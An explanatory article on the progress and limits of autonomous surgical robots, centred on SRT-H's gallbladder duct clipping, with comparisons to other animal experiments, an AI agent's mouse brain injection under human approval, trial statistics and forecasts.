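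Bile leaves the gallbladder through the cystic duct, and blood reaches it through the cystic artery. Before removing the gallbladder, a surgeon closes both tubes with clips and cuts between the clips. She must be sure she has the right tubes, because cutting the main duct that drains the liver is one of the most serious mistakes in this operation.

SRT-H learned the clipping and cutting by *imitation learning*, in which software copies recorded examples to learn how to turn camera images into movements. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, about 18,300 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. A person steered a research version of the da Vinci robot while computers recorded the video and the position of each instrument. Two research assistants, who were not clinicians, gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them, although news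 reports say that the robot learned from surgeons. One of the assistants worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders.

A gallbladder can be removed only once, so the assistants mostly practised with clips that did not lock and scissors they did not fully close. They placed a real clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition. In about 5,200 demonstrations, they started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

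*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes software with two parts. Every three seconds, a planner processes the five most recent camera frames and produces the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also flags whether something needs correcting and, if so, produces a correction such as "move right arm to the right". A lower-level program receives the correction if there is one and the step otherwise. It combines that instruction with the camera images to produce about two seconds of arm movement, and the cycle starts again.

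The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once. The planner then issues a correction, and the robot clips only one. Because the planner's instructions are in ordinary words, a person can read what the robot is about to do and correct it by speaking.

The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right flag 95%, but the right correction only 70%. A wrong correction does little harm if the instrument is in empty space, because the planner can correct it three seconds later.

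### What people still did

The phase has 17 steps. In nine of them, the robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on each of the two tubes and cuts each tube once. In the other eight, it returns to the starting position after each clip or cut. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight organs, including when the researchers changed its starting position or added red dye to imitate blood.

The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved the instruments less and did so more smoothly. If the phase took a surgeon five minutes, the robot would need about seven, a minor difference in a whole operation. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they did not actually clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs.

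The more important limitation is that the robot started only after people had dissected the tissue around the duct and the artery until both were clearly visible, as Hansen and colleagues describe. Surgeons work out which tube is which during this dissection. People also loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors during the test.

The gallbladder project covered only clipping and cutting. The robot did not make the incisions, free the gallbladder from the liver or take it out of a body, although Choudhury (2025), in *Robot Performs Gallbladder Procedure Autonomously*, gives the impression that it separated the gallbladder from the liver. Other researchers are working on dissection. In the system described in *Feedback Matters* (2025), a person sets the goal for the cut, the robot makes it, and software checks whether the tissue has separated and triggers another attempt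 if it hasn't.

### What eight successes can show

By the formula for cases without failures, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, or a success rate as low as 69%. Counting the 136 individual steps instead gives the same lower limit if the steps are independent. Each step could still fail up to 2.2% of the time, and at that rate a sequence of 17 would succeed 69% of the time.

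Long operations are hard for robots because the chance of a failure grows with each step. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.99^17, or 84%. A robot with that success rate would still have roughly a one in four chance of completing eight operations in a row. For the whole phase to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time.

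Self-correction can make up much of the difference. If each step went wrong 10% of the time and the robot corrected nothing, all 17 steps would succeed only 17% of the time. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of these mistakes, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole phase 84% of the time. But this works only for mistakes that can be repaired. The robot can try again after missing the gallbladder with its grasper, but not after cutting the wrong duct.

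Success in the test also meant finishing the steps, whereas patients need to know how often the operation injures someone. Studies of keyhole gallbladder removal mostly report bile duct injuries in 1 to 5 of every 1,000 operations. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is below 3 in 1,000, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without an injury, or nearly 1,600 if there were one injury.

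Even this test could reject a good robot. A robot with a true injury rate of 3 in 1,000, in the middle of the range for surgeons, would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A robot three times safer would have a 37% chance.

A randomised trial could compare the robot with surgeons directly, but it would have to be larger, with about 7,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 6 injuries per 1,000. American surgeons remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year, so there are enough patients, but it would be difficult to collect enough evidence to justify asking the first ones to take part.

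### Robots in live animals

In 2022, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together pieces of bowel in four live pigs through small incisions. STAR was an earlier project of Axel Krieger, who led the SRT-H research. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the robot's stitches were more consistent in spacing and size than those of expert surgeons. Even spacing matters because a gap between stitches can let the contents of the bowel leak into the abdomen.

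STAR needed more preparation than SRT-H. It required specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reports that a person approved the plan before the robot started. In one set of live-animal tests, STAR placed about 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. At that rate, about seven stitches in a join of 20 would have needed adjusting. SRT-H worked without markers, but on dead tissue rather than in live animals.

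A newer system from Seoul operated on live animals without markers, though for less than a minute at a time. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations by a surgeon on four rabbits. They then had two robot arms operate on four other rabbits to remove the appendix. The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the software which phase came next. In three of the rabbits, the robot grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electric current, in runs of 15, 17 and 34 seconds.

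In the fourth rabbit, the position of one arm triggered a safety limit that stopped it at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later, with no visible abnormality. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%. The researchers don't claim that the robot was fully autonomous.

The researchers had meant the software to recognise the phases by itself, but in the live rabbits its choice of phase matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of the control steps. They attribute this to the change of camera. SRT-H's planner made the equivalent decision correctly 97% of the time, but it was tested on organs much like those it had been trained on.

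Yee and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which another robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed a clip in a live animal. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs, but it controlled only the camera. It gave a steadier view than a human assistant did. If the robot points the camera the wrong way, the surgeon can stop until she can see again, so it is reasonable to test it in a long operation.

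No comparable results in patients have followed. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence for autonomous surgery as still mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from research done before testing on patients.

### The AI agent that injected a mouse's brain

In October 2026, Exin Therapeutics, a small biotechnology company in San Francisco, claimed that an AI agent had performed brain surgery on a mouse. The agent, software that can operate other programs or machines, was built on Anthropic's language model Sonnet 5. The company's chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, described the experiment in posts on X, and news outlets relied on his account. The demonstration involved only one animal and had no comparison group.

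The mouse had a form of epilepsy. Ocana-Santero's team gave the agent a spreadsheet of 19 possible gene therapies and three research papers. The agent chose a therapy and a target in the brain, calculated the coordinates and moved a motorised rig to make the injection, while checking camera images for bleeding. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse*, Ocana-Santero acknowledged that surgical robots with better mechanics exist but said that people decide which operation those robots perform. He knew of no earlier case in which an agent had chosen a treatment and a brain target and then delivered the treatment to a living mammal.

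People kept the following steps:

- They selected the 19 therapies and gave the agent its goal.
- A surgeon opened the skull, which the agent was not allowed to do.
- A veterinarian approved every irreversible step and held a switch that could cut the power to the motors.
- The team dealt with a fault in the rig's coordinates.

The fault resembles the registration errors that can misdirect a bone-cutting robot. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* reports that someone had moved the rig by hand during a pause, so the software had the wrong position for the needle. It then calculated a target at 34 millimetres on an axis that extends only to 30, and a safety check blocked the movement. The agent correctly stopped after a second failed attempt. But the check worked because the target was out of range. If the rig had been off by one millimetre, the target could have been within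 range but in the wrong part of the brain.

The procedure took about an hour instead of the usual 45 minutes because of waiting for human approvals, according to Felesteen's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يجري جراحة في دماغ فأر حي باستخدام ذراع آلية*, an Arabic report based on a Wired article. That seems a reasonable delay for review before each irreversible step. The mouse reportedly recovered well, but nobody yet knows whether it has fewer seizures. Choosing a therapy from a list and injecting it at fixed coordinates inside a rigid skull also provides little evidence about whether a robot could remove a gallbladder.

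### Bleeding, breathing and touch

A pig organ on a laboratory bench has no blood pressure, so an artery that SRT-H clipped badly would not have bled, and the test could not show whether the clips would hold in a patient. Red dye changes the colour of the image, but unlike blood from a torn vessel, it doesn't keep flowing until it hides the tear from the camera. When a vessel tears, a surgeon has to clear the blood, press on the tissue and find the source before the patient loses too much. The software of Gao and colleagues sometimes identified the wrong stage of the operation when blood or smoke covered the view.

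Breathing moves a patient's organs, whereas in the laboratory setup for SRT-H's training data, one robotic arm held the organ still and a rack supported it from below. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 review, lists breathing, contractions of the gut and the similar texture of different organs among the reasons living anatomy is hard for robots. In the chest, the lungs move close to the body's largest vessels, which will probably delay autonomy there, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

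More data could probably solve much of the problem of movement. After training on other live rabbits, the software coped with the rabbits' breathing for up to 34 seconds. Training first on dead rabbits helped only when the team had few live demonstrations, and made almost no difference when it used all 849. Developers may therefore need a large new set of recordings from living bodies before the success of SRT-H carries over to patients, and practice on severe bleeding would have to come from animals or simulators.

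A surgeon also feels how firmly tissue resists, which helps her stop pulling before it tears. The training data for SRT-H consisted of video and instrument positions, so the software could learn about force only from its visible effects. Better sensors can supply some of the missing information. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September. Force feedback helps the surgeon at the console immediately, but an autonomous robot would need training data that included recorded forces.

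### Unusual anatomy and rare complications

While collecting the training data, the Johns Hopkins team excluded about 10% of the pig organs because of abnormal anatomy, in which the artery crossed the duct or branched. This was a sensible way to start, but a surgeon who finds a branched artery during an operation can't exclude the patient. The surgeon has to know how to proceed or call a colleague who does.

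If one organ in ten is unusual, there is a 43% chance that eight randomly chosen organs include no unusual ones. Researchers would need about 3,000 unselected organs to collect 300 unusual ones. More data would help, but a robot should also be able to recognise anatomy it has not trained on and escalate to a surgeon. That ability needs a separate test, using unusual cases that the developers kept out of the training data.

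Complications are even rarer. The 5,200 recovery demonstrations began with misplaced instruments rather than injuries. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a public set of recordings from 99 human gallbladder operations with a surgical robot. At a bile duct injury rate of 3 in 1,000, a set of this size has only about a one in four chance of containing even one such injury. Collecting 100 examples would require recording roughly 33,000 operations.

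Hospitals have far more video than robot recordings, since surgeons still perform most keyhole operations by hand. *SurgVIL* (2026) attempts to train robots from such videos. But software has to estimate the instruments' positions from the picture, and Yee and colleagues report errors of 6 to 12 millimetres when it does. They consider a depth error of 2.7 millimetres enough to stop their robot from lifting the appendix. Their sensors are more accurate and fit on ordinary instruments, so they could turn many more operations into training data, but no hospital could ethically injure patients to fill the remaining gap in the data.

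### Taking over before an irreversible cut

A surgeon who watches the robot and can take over is the obvious safeguard, but she may react too late to prevent an injury. The rabbit experiment limited instrument speed to 5 centimetres a second. If a surgeon needs half a second to react, an instrument at that speed travels 2.5 centimetres, far enough to reach an important vessel. She may react more slowly after watching the robot perform perfectly for weeks.

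Developers could slow the robot near dangerous structures or block it from entering certain areas. But training the robot on more data won't make surgeons react faster, and stopping it won't undo a cut it has already made. Researchers would have to measure how well surgeons take over, for example by having a robot make planned errors in simulators or animals and counting how many the surgeons stop in time.

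SRT-H might allow a safer arrangement, because the robot already pauses for someone to load a clip or change an instrument. A surgeon could use these pauses to approve each of the six clips and two cuts in advance. She would then review each action before it happened, as the veterinarian did with the mouse, and would have more than half a second to do so. This would save less of her time, and it would be harder to use during heavy bleeding, when waiting is dangerous.

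### No agreed way to test the whole system

Silent trials work well for a sepsis alert but less well for a surgical robot. Software could predict each movement during an operation on a patient while the surgeon ignored it. But if the robot had been operating and had pulled the tissue slightly further left than the surgeon did, the next image would have been different, and so would every later decision. The silent trial could therefore show that the software recognises anatomy in patients, but not that it can operate on them.

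Tests on past records can even lead developers to choose the most dangerous version of a tool. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their software by how closely they matched recorded movements, then ran each one 16 times in a simulator. As they let training change more of the network that processes the camera images, the average error against the recordings fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulator runs that ended because an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

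Simulators allow thousands of runs without harming anyone, but they introduce errors of their own. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes testing robot software in AI-generated scenes, including the clipping of a gallbladder duct. It counts a run as a failure if impossible physics affects the result. A scene can look realistic and still show tissue tearing incorrectly, so the results need checking against real tissue.

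Regulators and surgeons have not agreed on what should come next, such as how many live animals a robot must operate on, which complications it must handle, or when a surgeon may stop approving each step. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls for fail-safe mechanisms and for new regulation that accounts for decisions shared between people and machines. Regulators and surgeons can't determine from data what level of risk is acceptable for a patient who might have had a human surgeon instead.

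Updates make the problem harder. The SRT-H team would like the system to keep improving by learning from human interventions. That is attractive for research, but a robot that learns after each operation differs from the one that passed the last test. Even small changes can greatly affect safety. When Yee and colleagues had their software replan after every movement instead of every third, unsafe runs in the simulator rose from 19% to 69%. Someone would have to decide which updates require testing over another 1,000 operations.

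### Forecasts

In Johns Hopkins University's announcement, relayed by The Robot Report, Krieger said that the work on SRT-H brings autonomous systems "significantly closer" to clinical use. Ji Woong Kim, the lead author, went further and said it shows that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". Eight organs are too few to show reliability in patients, but the researchers have some reason for optimism. In 2024 the team's robot could do tasks lasting a few seconds, such as lifting tissue or handling a needle. A year later it completed a 17-step sequence lasting minutes.

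The predicted shortage of surgeons is a good reason to pursue the research. Hansen and colleagues cite a prediction that the United States will be short about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030, and places with few surgeons might benefit most from autonomous robots. A robot that needs an expert surgeon beside it all day would not relieve that shortage, though it might reduce the surgeon's workload or make her results more consistent.

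According to ECNS, a Chinese news service, Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus would surpass the world's best surgeons within three years. Musk heads Tesla and so has a commercial interest in Optimus. STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons, but a surgeon also has to decide whether to operate, recognise unusual anatomy and deal with a bleeding artery. A surgeon steered the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from pigs in San Diego.

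His date is unlikely because, before the trial could begin, developers would need a robot that can do the whole operation in live animals, including the dissection and the complications, and a regulator willing to allow the first trial on patients. By late 2026, the published live-animal results covered stitching bowel, removing an appendix with a surgeon choosing the phases, and smaller tasks. The trial itself could be finished in about a year if ten hospitals each did two of the 1,000 operations a week. Three years might be enough for impressive demonstrations, but probably not for evidence that a robot is safer than the best surgeons.

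Surgeons writing in *Frontiers in Science* want surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers, which would still allow robots to take over some of the work. *From the operating room to the cloud* predicts that well-defined tasks will be automated one at a time, with surgeons gradually moving from steering the instruments to supervising the robot. Jeffrey Jopling, a surgeon on the SRT-H team, compares this to how trainees master different parts of an operation at different rates. Moving the camera or holding tissue aside would be a better first task than cutting a duct, because the surgeon has more chance to correct the robot before it hurts the patient.
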